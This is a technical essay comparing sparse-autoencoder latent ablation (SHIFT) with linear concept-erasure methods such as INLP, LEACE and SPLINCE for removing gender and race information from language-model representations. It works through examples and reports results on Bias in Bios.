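The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the latent's activation, and setting an activation of f to 0 changes it by −f. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all latents.

This estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between f and 0. When Marks and colleagues compared it with exact effects, it was usually close but too small in the earliest layers. They switched to integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over ten points between 0 and f. They then summed each latent's effects over the tokens of a text and averaged over texts.

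On the ambiguous set, a latent for "she" and a latent for "nurse" both reduce the loss. The estimated effect shows which latents the classifier uses, but not which it should use, so a large effect alone is not a reason to ablate a latent.

### A simpler score at the probe's own layer

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, found that with newer SAE designs, a single SAE at one layer can do the job. If that is the layer the probe reads, no gradient is needed. They score latent i as

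score = (vᵢ · w) × (average fᵢ on one class − average fᵢ on the other)

where vᵢ is the latent's decoder direction and w is the probe's weight vector. The first factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The second is how much more active the latent is on one class than on the other.

The score follows from the formula for an SAE. If we replace x with the sum of latents in the probe's output, w·x + c, latent i contributes fᵢ(vᵢ · w). The scores of all latents, plus a term for the reconstruction error, therefore add up to the gap between the two classes' average outputs. The example below uses invented numbers for a probe that outputs high values for nurses.

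| Latent | vᵢ · w | Average on nurses | Average on professors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.52 |
| Nursing terms | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Universities | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| Full stops | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The latent for full stops moves the probe's output more than any other latent, but it scores zero because it is equally active on both classes. The scores add up to 3.06. If the actual gap between the classes were 3.6, the other 0.54 would come from the reconstruction error, and ablating latents could not remove it.

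### Ways of choosing latents

Researchers choose latents in several ways, which differ mainly in whether they need to know anyone's gender or race.

| Method | How it selects latents | Needs gender or race labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A person reads the latents with the largest effects on the classifier | No |
| Language-model judge | A language model rates those latents instead | No |
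| Gender probe | Highest scores for a probe trained to predict gender | Yes |
| Correlation | Strongest correlation between activation and the label | Yes |
| Sparse regression on gender or race | Latents that keep a non-zero weight in the regression | Yes |
| Sparse regression on occupation | The same, followed by human judgement | No |

Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how strongly each latent related to each concept, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave it the five passages that activated the latent most strongly, out of 10,000 samples of web text, and the five tokens the latent promoted most. The judge often gave related latents a 0, so they counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. They also labelled 60 latents by hand and used them to adjust the prompt. The judge's agreement with the researchers was then a modest 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, measured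 by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Missing a latent's link to gender leaves gender information in place, and missing its link to profession can lead to the removal of information that the classifier needs.

The gender-probe method replaces the biased occupation probe in the score with a probe trained on gender labels. It needs no judge and takes seconds once the activations are stored. Marks and colleagues had selected latents in a similar way, using gender labels from the balanced set, as a rough upper limit for SHIFT. Their own judgements, made without those labels, gave equally good average accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues found that the language-model judge rated most of the latents chosen with a gender probe as interpretable.

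Correlation does not measure how the classifier or model uses a latent. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compare selecting latents by correlation with selecting them by gradient-based effects. They also test the latents that both methods select and those that only the effects select. They expected correlation to find latents that respond to a demographic group in the input, and effects to find latents that influence the output. These sets can differ a great deal, since a model may detect a person's race with some latents and produce a stereotype with others.

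Sparse regression predicts a label from the activations of all latents together, with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights that sets most weights to exactly zero. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used it to predict whether a patient was Black or White from hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the regression had to find indirect signals too. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead predict occupation and pick out the gender latents by hand, which reduces the computation needed for the first step of SHIFT. If several latents carry nearly the same information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and give the others a weight of zero. This is fine for prediction but a drawback for removal, because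 the other latents matter just as much there.

Human and automated judgments of what a latent represents both depend on the text the judge sees. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent that a public database describes as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" but that fires on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, supposedly about highway development, fires on terms related to blood flow, apparently because of words like "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions based on clinical text. Anyone debiasing biographies or résumés should likewise interpret latents using that kind of text, which requires no labels.

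### Zeroing, averaging and partial suppression

Setting a latent to zero can disrupt a classifier trained with that latent intact. In the example above, ignoring the reconstruction error and the constant c, the classifier's average output is 5.10 for nurses and 2.04 for professors, so the midpoint threshold is 3.57. Zeroing the pronoun latent lowers the averages to 3.50 and 1.96. The classifier now labels the average nurse a professor, even though the remaining latents still separate the two occupations.

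Replacing the latent with its average over both classes, 1.05, avoids this problem. The outputs become 4.34 and 2.80, and the threshold of 3.57 is still halfway between them. Retraining the classifier also works, because it moves the threshold. Without either remedy, accuracy on occupation would be low and dependence on gender would be small. Someone might then conclude that the ablation had destroyed information about occupation, when it had only shifted the outputs.

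Shan and Mueller argue that zero is a principled value to set a latent to, and that zeroing latents in a well-trained SAE is equivalent to setting activations to their mean. This approximation is reasonable for a latent that rarely fires, because its mean is close to zero, but poor for a latent that tracks female pronouns in biographies, because it is active in a large share of the texts.

Zeroing and averaging both give a latent the same value for every text. Partial suppression reduces its activation by an amount that depends on how strongly it indicates the concept. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose a version called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). It first estimates how a latent's activations are distributed for each concept, using labelled examples. For an activation f, it then computes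 the probability π(f) that the text belongs to the target concept, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

π(f) = p(f | target) / [sum of p(f | concept) over all concepts]

The new activation is (1 − π(f))·f. Values typical only of the target concept drop to nearly zero, and values common elsewhere change less. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's average stay the same because the probability estimates are unreliable there.

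Fereidouni and colleagues tested the method on topics, emotions, parts of speech and named entities, using Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They measured selectivity as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others, and computed a similar score from the model's confidence. Full zeroing scored worst of the five methods in 36 of 40 cases for the SAEs. For one Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents, full zeroing raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) by 1.7 to 5.5, depending on the dataset, while APP raised it by 0.08 to 0.34.

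However, much of zeroing's poor performance may come from the choice of latents. Fereidouni and colleagues zeroed the latents that were most active for the target concept, even if they were just as active for other concepts. In a smaller SAE, about 18% of the 80 most active latents were the same for all four parts of speech. Karvonen and colleagues' score would have excluded many of these. Range masking, another of the partial methods, also picks highly active latents but suppresses them only when their values are typical of the target. On the SAE with about 65,000 latents, it was more selective than zeroing on three datasets and slightly less selective on two when measured by accuracy, and more selective on all five when measured by confidence.

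These results may not carry over to gender or race, which the study did not test. With only two groups, an activation equally common in both has π = ½, so APP's formula halves it even if it concerns only occupation. The formula would remove only one fourteenth of an activation equally common across fourteen topics.

Partial suppression also leaves information behind. AURA, another method in the comparison, multiplies a latent by a factor specific to that latent and uses the same factor for every text. If the factor for a gender latent is 0.2, a new probe can recover everything by giving the latent five times the weight. Retraining on the ambiguous set, the fourth step of SHIFT, would encourage this. Partial suppression therefore suits a model whose later layers stay fixed better than a classifier that will be retrained.

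### Gender information in the reconstruction error

No method of ablating latents comes with a guarantee like the one for LEACE. After ablation at a single layer, the difference between women's and men's average activations is

d′ = [sum over the remaining latents of (average fᵢ for women − average fᵢ for men)·vᵢ] + (average ε for women − average ε for men)

Linear guardedness requires d′ to be zero. LEACE makes d′ zero on the examples used to fit it, whereas SHIFT removes only some of the terms in the sum and leaves the error term unchanged.

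An SAE that captures 95% of the activation variance may still miss much more than 5% of the gender information, because gender accounts for only part of the variance. If the reconstruction error ε contains gender information, leakage falls as one ablates more latents and then levels off above chance. Training a gender probe on ε alone tests this directly. Marks and colleagues' method also estimates the effects of the error terms, which show how much a classifier relies on them.

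The reconstruction error doesn't always undo an ablation. When Marks and colleagues removed a few latents involved in matching verbs to their subjects but left all the errors in place, Pythia-70M could no longer do the task. This shows that the model's later layers could not use whatever the errors contained, though a newly trained probe might have.

Some studies, including Ahsan and Wallace's, replace the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, doing this to the residual stream at a single layer raised the next-token prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58. A change in the model's decisions may therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the ablated latent. Running the model on the reconstruction with no latents ablated separates the two effects.

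### One attribute spread over many latents

SHIFT switched off 55 latents to remove a single binary attribute. Many of them detected gendered pronouns or names, which suggests that no single latent captured gender in general. SAEs often split a general concept into specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole.

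Ablating one of these latents leaves the others in place. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of how models represent the assistant and its personas, gives this as a reason single ablations understate the effect of a group of latents. It adds that a model reads the same information from several tokens, so it can rebuild at one position what an ablation removed at another.

When an attribute is spread across many latents, ablating them one at a time changes almost nothing, ablating them together changes a lot, and leakage falls slowly as the number of ablated latents grows. Small effects from single ablations are weak evidence by themselves. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) zeroed individual model components, not SAE latents, that responded unusually strongly to stereotypes. The average effect on the likelihood of stereotyped sentences was 0.03% or less for every type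 of component. The paper concludes that many redundant components represent stereotypes together. But the effects would also be small if the chosen components played no part in producing stereotypes. Zeroing all of them at once would help distinguish these explanations.

### Hedging and absorption

A latent with an obvious meaning may still represent more than one concept. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an SAE has too few latents to represent every concept, a latent for one concept also picks up part of any correlated concept that has no latent of its own.

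Chanin and colleagues' simplest example has two concepts with perpendicular directions and an SAE with one latent. The second concept occurs only when the first does, in 20% of those cases. Ideally, the latent would represent only the first concept. But the activation contains 0.2 units of the second direction on average when the latent fires, so including a little of that direction reduces the average squared error. The trained latent's cosine similarity with the second concept was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. If two concepts rarely occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second instead. They call this mixing of concepts hedging.

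Most nurses in web text are women, so an SAE could learn a nursing latent that contains a small female component. The latent would fire more strongly on female nurses than on male nurses with the same job description. Someone running SHIFT would see a latent about nursing and keep it. Afterwards, the classifier would still do worse on male nurses than on female ones, and a probe could still pick up some gender information among nurses. Hedging can also put some nursing information into a latent for women. Ablating that latent then removes information about occupation, and accuracy falls for nurses of both genders.

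Comparing a kept latent's average activation on male and female nurses can reveal the problem, but it requires gender labels. It also can't prove that hedging is the cause, since men and women may write different things about the same job.

Ahsan and Wallace found a latent for Black patients that fires on "African American", but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. It is hard to tell whether the language model itself associates these things or the SAE merged concepts that the model represents separately. Either way, ablating the latent removes some clinical information along with information about race.

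Absorption is a different fault that occurs when one concept implies another. For example, an SAE might have one latent for women and another for women's colleges. A biography of someone who graduated from a women's college should activate both. But training penalises active latents, so the SAE can instead add the female direction to the college latent's decoder and keep the general latent inactive on such texts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this lowers the training loss in a simple setting with two such concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, describes how a latent in a real SAE might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

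A person inspecting the college latent could reasonably conclude that it is about education and keep it. Ablating the latent for women would then remove gender from most biographies but not from those of women's college graduates. Average leakage could be low while gender remained obvious in a small, odd-looking subset of texts. Testing leakage separately on texts where none of the ablated latents fired could reveal such cases. So could looking for latents whose decoder directions point partly along the mean difference between women and men, regardless of how those latents are described.

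Changing the SAE's size doesn't solve both problems, because absorption gets worse with more latents and hedging gets worse with fewer. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and checking how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones. Hedging fell sharply as SAEs got larger but never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring small subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. Those subsets behave like small SAEs, so they show more hedging.

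### Interpretable latents with little effect

A latent can identify a group well and still have almost no influence on the model's decisions. Ahsan and Wallace's best race latent in Gemma-2-9B distinguished Black from White patients with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. When Ahsan and Wallace zeroed all the race latents they could find, seven in one model and nine in another, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" in clinical tasks changed by at most 2.9%. Ablating race latents in five layers at once did not help. Turning up a single race latent, however, strongly affected the model's predictions about whether a patient would become belligerent, so the model can use the latent even though its ordinary decisions in the clinical tasks hardly depend on it.

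A latent's interpretability is a poor guide to how much changing it will affect a model's output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable their latents were and how well they steered a model's output. Among latents selected for being effective, the correlation was close to zero. The study steered by amplifying latents, so the figures for ablation could differ.

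The effect of ablation also depends on the choice of SAE. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) ablated stereotype-related latents one at a time in several families of SAEs and measured the change in bias on a multilingual stereotype dataset. Latents from Llama-Scope, a public collection of SAEs for a Llama model, reduced bias the most, while the effect was close to zero for two multilingual collections. When an ablation has no effect, the attribute may be unimportant to the model's output, or the SAE may have failed to isolate it. Projecting out the mean-difference direction at the same layer helps distinguish these cases. If that changes the output and ablating the latents doesn't, the model was using information that the chosen latents missed.

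## Why the methods differ when gender and occupation are correlated

Because gender and occupation are correlated, erasing gender with LEACE and ablating a gender latent can produce quite different activations, even when both methods work as intended.

### An example with 80% agreement

Let g be +1 for women and −1 for men, and let p be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. Both genders and both occupations are equally common, and g and p agree for 80% of people. The activation is simply (g, p). An SAE has a pure gender latent with strength g and decoder direction (1, 0). (Real latents can't have negative strengths, so an SAE would need one latent for women and one for men, but the result is the same.)

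Ablating the latent gives (0, p), which leaves occupation intact and removes all information about gender except what occupation implies. Guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every professor is still right 80% of the time.

LEACE starts from the group averages, which are (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men. The first entry alone predicts gender perfectly, so LEACE uses it to measure gender and subtracts g·(1, 0.6):

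(g, p) − g·(1, 0.6) = (0, p − 0.6g)

With LEACE, the squared change in the activations is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36 for everyone. With a perpendicular projection along the mean difference, it would be about 1.53 on average. Ablating the latent gives a squared change of only 1, but it doesn't make the group averages equal, as LEACE requires.

The first entry is now zero under both methods. The second entry, which an occupation classifier would read, looks like this:

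| | Share of people | Latent ablated | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female professor | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male professor | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |
| Women's average minus men's | | 1.2 | 0 |

LEACE has made the averages equal, but anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can now determine their gender exactly. A nonlinear classifier can recover gender without being given the occupation, because the four groups have four different values. The second entry had no such gender signal before the edit, and LEACE added it to cancel the difference in averages.

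This can reverse a classifier's bias. Suppose the second entry also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, which leaves LEACE's formula unchanged. A logistic regression trained on the unedited activations recognises about 95% of female nurses and 62% of male nurses. If we apply LEACE and retrain the classifier, it recognises 66% of female nurses and 95% of male nurses. If we instead ablate the pure latent and retrain, it recognises 84% of both.

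### Why LEACE's guarantee still holds

After LEACE, the sign of the second entry still matches gender 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which concerns convex losses. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas a convex loss such as cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more. If we use the second entry as a score for "woman", female nurses score 0.4, which is right but not confident, and female professors score −1.6, which is wrong and more confident. The average cross-entropy is 0.77, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving everyone even odds. Every other non-zero weight on the entry also does worse than even odds, so a probe trained with cross-entropy would make gender appear to be gone.

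An occupation classifier can reveal gender in the same way, because its final labels depend on thresholds. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that the labels from a two-way classifier can't reveal a guarded attribute, but the proof assumes that anyone predicting the attribute can give only one of two fixed confidence levels. This assumption in effect makes guardedness a condition on accuracy, and LEACE's output in the example doesn't meet that condition. There, a two-way occupation classifier with its threshold at zero gives labels that match gender 80% of the time.

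Ravfogel and colleagues show that when a linear classifier has more than two classes, its predicted labels can sometimes reveal the attribute completely. This can happen because picking the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores are linear. In the example, a linear classifier with four job categories could assign a different category to each of the values −1.6, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, so each category would contain only one gender.

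### Equality overall or within each occupation

No linear method can avoid this conflict. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are professors. Suppose also that a linear score averages N for both male and female nurses, and P for both male and female professors. Then the average is 0.8N + 0.2P for all women and 0.2N + 0.8P for all men. These are equal only if N = P, which means the average score no longer differs between nurses and professors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this for any two-valued task and attribute that are correlated.

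The paper proposes task-conditional LEACE, which requires the genders to have equal average representations within each occupation instead of overall. In the example, it produces (0.6p, p), which contains the same information as (0, p). Fitting it requires gender and occupation labels, but applying it does not.

The paper tested this on chest radiographs, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's area under the ROC curve from 0.907 to 0.731, while the task-conditional version lowered it only to 0.865. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without before erasure, but harder after LEACE, the same reversal as in the example. A small neural network's area under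 the curve fell by only 0.021 after LEACE, which suggests that most of the task information remained in nonlinear form.

On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the task-conditional version had a clear advantage only in the most correlated third of pairs. When the attributes were almost unrelated, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one.

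The right target depends on the use. An employer who wants a classifier to treat male and female nurses alike needs equality within each occupation, and fitting LEACE on heavily skewed data can make their treatment less equal. If someone publishes activations and wants linear probes trained on them to predict gender no better than a constant guess, they need LEACE, fitted on data like those being published. Ablating a pure gender latent can't achieve this, because probes can still use occupation to predict gender.

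### Perfect correlation and no correlation

On the ambiguous set of male professors and female nurses, p = g for everyone, so the activation is (g, g). The group averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and LEACE leaves (0, 0), which erases occupation along with gender. A classifier trained on the result can learn nothing. Task-conditional LEACE can't help, because neither occupation includes both genders. Ablating the pure latent still gives (0, p), and a classifier retrained on this must use occupation.

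Suppose someone instead fits LEACE on data in which gender and occupation are independent. The group averages there are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so LEACE subtracts g·(1, 0). It then turns any new text, including text from the ambiguous set, into (0, p), just as ablating the pure latent does. But in a population where g and p agree 80% of the time, the averages for women and men after erasure differ by 1.2 for both methods, so gender is no longer linearly guarded.

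Part of the apparent difference between SAEs and linear erasure therefore comes from the data used to fit them. An SAE learns its directions from a large body of general text, where many women are not nurses and many men are not professors. A study that fits LEACE only on the skewed task data compares two datasets as well as two methods.

LEACE removes a single direction for a binary attribute, but a model may represent gender along one direction for nurses and another for professors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that LEACE then leaves gender linearly detectable within at least one occupation, even if gender and occupation are independent overall. In an extreme case, the activation is a single number equal to g × p, where g and p are gender and occupation, each coded as ±1. If g and p are independent and each value is equally common, this number alone gives no information about gender,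 but anyone who also knows the occupation can work out gender exactly.

### A latent with an impure direction

So far the gender latent has had the direction (1, 0). Suppose instead that its direction also contains some occupation, so that ablating it subtracts g·(1, 0.3). The SAE can still reconstruct every activation perfectly if its occupation latent has strength p − 0.3g. Ablating the gender latent now leaves (0, p − 0.3g), whose second coordinate is 0.7 for female nurses and 1.3 for male nurses. The averages for women and men still differ by 0.6, so gender isn't linearly guarded, whereas LEACE does guard it. Anyone who knows the occupation can also recover gender exactly, as with LEACE but not with the pure latent.

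If the impurity is 0.6 instead of 0.3, ablation gives exactly LEACE's result. The direction (1, 0.6) is also the one that minimises squared reconstruction error when a latent has strength g and the SAE has no latent for occupation. Hedging, the tendency of an SAE with too few latents to mix correlated concepts, therefore makes ablation act more like LEACE on correlated data. A negative impurity moves ablation away from LEACE's result. For example, subtracting g·(1, −0.3) leaves female nurses at 1.3 and male nurses at 0.7, so a classifier would still favour people who fit the stereotype.

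Impurity in the latent's strength does less harm than impurity in its direction. If the strength is g + 0.3p and the direction is (1, 0), ablation leaves (−0.3p, p), which depends only on occupation. The texts that activate a latent most strongly show what affects its strength, not what its direction contains, so a latent can look purely about gender and still have a direction that contains occupation. Comparing the decoder direction with the mean difference between genders, computed on data in which gender and occupation are independent, would reveal the occupation component.

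### Does linear erasure need special labelled data?

Marks and colleagues write that concept erasure methods, including INLP and LEACE, rely on "disambiguating labeled data", in which the intended attribute predicts the task label better than the unwanted one does. They say SHIFT's main advantage is that it doesn't need such data. They are clearly right about LEACE on the ambiguous set, where it can't distinguish gender from occupation.

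However, LEACE needs only gender labels, and the texts don't have to come from the task. Suitable texts are easy to make for gender and race. A program can swap the names and pronouns in the ambiguous set, which gives every male professor a female counterpart with an otherwise identical biography. In the example, this pairs (−1, −1) with (1, −1), and (1, 1) with (−1, 1). The average difference between women and men is then (2, 0), which has no occupation component. A language model can also write biographies for all four combinations of gender and occupation, or a program can label general web text by its pronouns, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues labelled Bias in Bios. For race, résumé experiments already use pairs that differ only in the applicant's name.

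Swapping pronouns doesn't change words like "husband" or the name of a women's college, so a direction computed from the swapped text may miss part of the gender information. Removing a direction computed from names will also remove some other information that names carry, such as class. If a language model generates the data and writes more about caring for others in biographies of women, the data will contain the correlation they were supposed to break.

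SHIFT also depends on information from outside the task. Marks and colleagues interpreted the latents using passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, which they acknowledge is additional unlabelled data. They used no extra biographies or labelled data. But a person's judgement that a latent is about gender works much like a label. SHIFT needs 67 such judgements about latents, while LEACE needs labels for many texts, most of which a program can supply.

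The argument for using latents is much stronger when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. Nobody can write a counterexample for an attribute they haven't thought of, but someone who inspects latents may come across it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose classes come from different sources, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source. Another example is a model trained on human approval, when everything the overseers approved of in training was also good behaviour. In such cases, examples that separate the unwanted signal from the intended one may be impossible to get. For gender and race they are easy to get, so needing them is a minor drawback of linear erasure.

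### SPLINCE

Sometimes the only data available for fitting are correlated, and the user still wants linear guardedness. LEACE then weakens the occupation signal, as it did in the example. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method that prevents this, called SPLINCE (or SPLICE in some versions of the paper). Its matrix A must meet two conditions:

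A·Cov(x, gender) = 0 and A·Cov(x, occupation) = Cov(x, occupation)

The first condition gives linear guardedness, and the second preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Among all matrices that meet both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least.

In the example with 80% agreement, the two covariances are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The results of the three methods are closely related:

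| Method | Edited activation | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (p − 0.6g)·(0, 1) | 1.36 |
| Perpendicular projection | (p − 0.6g)·(−0.44, 0.74) | 1.53 |
| SPLINCE | (p − 0.6g)·(0.94, 1.56) | 2.13 |

All three methods keep only the number p − 0.6g, but they place it along different directions. SPLINCE restores the size of the occupation signal, so the second entry again averages 1 for nurses. However, that entry is 0.63 for female nurses and 2.5 for male nurses, so gender is still fully recoverable within each occupation.

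Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two projections remove the same directions, an invertible linear map connects their outputs. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation therefore makes the same predictions after either projection, as long as its loss has a unique minimum. SPLINCE can change the predictions only when the retraining penalises large weights or the later layers stay fixed. With a penalty, it probably helps because the classifier can use a larger signal with smaller weights.

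They tested the first case by training BERT to tell professors from people in other occupations, on training sets where gender and the label agreed for 50% to 90% of biographies. The test set had no such correlation. SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy grew with the correlation. At 90%, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the task label, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by design. The advantage disappeared when they made the penalty very small, as the theorem predicts. It also disappeared on the full set of 28 occupations after retraining, possibly because gender and occupation are less strongly correlated there.

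For the second case, they edited the last layer of Llama models and measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on a profession's stereotype (plumber or nurse) and its factual gender (waiter or waitress). In Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. For factual gender, the multipliers were 15.7, 12.1 and 24.3, in the same order, so SPLINCE made this model rely on factual gender more than it originally did. In Llama 3 8B, the multiplier for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a model's behaviour exactly.

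SPLINCE needs task labels as well as gender labels, and it changes the activations more than LEACE does. If c is the correlation between g and p in the example, the average squared change is 1 + c² for LEACE and (1 + c²)/(1 − c²) for SPLINCE. When g and p agree for 99% of people, c is 0.98 and the changes are 1.96 and 49.5. Large changes are especially risky inside a running model. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to more layers of Llama 2 7B, the model became less accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE has no solution on the ambiguous set, because the two covariances are the same vector and no matrix can both remove it and leave it unchanged.

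## Results on Bias in Bios

Experiments on Bias in Bios fall into two groups that hardly overlap. Papers on linear erasure mostly use all 28 occupations, keep the correlation between gender and occupation found in the web data, and measure the gap in true-positive rates. Papers on SAEs mostly use only nurses and professors, train on the ambiguous set, and test on the balanced set. Comparing figures across the two groups doesn't show which method is better, because an accuracy of 75% is good among 28 occupations but poor between two, where guessing gives 50%.

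### INLP across 28 occupations

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on 393,423 biographies, a quarter of which they kept for testing. They represented each biography in three ways: as word counts, as the sum of its words' FastText vectors, and as BERT's activation at its special first token. They didn't fine-tune FastText or BERT, and trained only a linear classifier to predict occupation. To get one number for bias, they took the root mean square of the gaps:

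RMS gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28]

This formula weights every occupation equally, although the dataset has about 80 times as many professors as rappers.

| | Word counts | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of INLP | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 78.2% → 80.1% | 78.1% → 73.0% | 80.9% → 75.2% |
| RMS gap | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women | 0.894 → 0.670 | 0.896 → 0.425 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

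With FastText and BERT, INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by five to six points. For BERT, that is about 5,600 more mistakes on the 98,344 test biographies. With word counts, accuracy went up, which the paper doesn't explain.

Word counts show what INLP changed, because each word has its own weight in the classifier. Averaged over occupations, the weights of "ms", "mr", "his" and "her" changed most. Some other words near the top of the list had no obvious connection to gender. INLP did more than delete names and pronouns. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted those, the correlation for word vectors stayed at 0.71, compared with 0.425 after INLP.

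INLP lowers accuracy more when the attribute and the task are more strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues varied this correlation in a second experiment, on tweets labelled as happy or sad and as African-American or Standard American English. When half of the happy tweets were in African-American English, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad tweets were in African-American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of that loss in accuracy is desirable. The original accuracy rose with the correlation, which suggests that the classifier was using dialect to predict mood, and a fair classifier would lose that gain. But 67% is also well below the 76% that the original classifier reached when dialect didn't help to predict mood, so INLP must have removed information about mood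 too.

### LEACE across 28 occupations

LEACE removes one direction instead of hundreds. The *LEACE* paper reports that, on BERT's activations for biographies, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, a somewhat larger drop than INLP's.

This correlation is easy to over-interpret because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps. It would stay the same if a method halved the gap in every occupation, and it would vanish if a method left the gaps as large as before but scattered them at random across occupations.

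Holstege and colleagues also report the size of the gap, in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds. They compared their own method, SPLINCE, with LEACE and spectral attribute removal (SAL). For a binary attribute, SAL is a perpendicular projection along the mean difference.

| | Accuracy, original classifier | Gap | Accuracy, retrained classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
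| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

LEACE barely lowers accuracy here, but it also does little to reduce the gap, which shrinks by two points without retraining the classifier and by one point with retraining. INLP halved the gap, which looks much better, but the two papers used different setups, so I wouldn't compare the exact numbers closely.

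The direction of the difference still makes sense, because the true-positive-rate gap compares men and women within an occupation, while LEACE equalises their averages over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round of INLP on biographies from a single occupation, which targets the within-occupation differences that the gap measures, and they removed 300 dimensions. Someone who cares about the gap should therefore try erasure within each occupation before concluding that linear erasure is too weak or that it must lower accuracy by five points.

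SAL's three-point loss disappears with retraining, because its projection mostly moves information to where the old weights don't use it. Accuracy without retraining is therefore a poor measure of how much information a method destroys, and this matters even more for SHIFT.

### SHIFT on nurses and professors

Marks and colleagues report three figures for each method on the balanced set: accuracy on occupation, how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, and worst-group accuracy. The first two determine a more informative pair. Let s be the accuracy on people who fit the stereotype (male professors and female nurses) and b the accuracy on people who break it (female professors and male nurses). When the classifier is wrong about a female professor, it calls her a nurse, which counts as matching her gender. So

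occupation accuracy = (s + b) / 2 and gender match = (s + 1 − b) / 2

Solving these equations gives s = occupation accuracy + gender match − 50% and b = occupation accuracy − gender match + 50%. The last two columns below use these formulas.

| Method | Occupation | Gender match | Worst group | Fits stereotype (s) | Breaks stereotype (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
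| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Concept-bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
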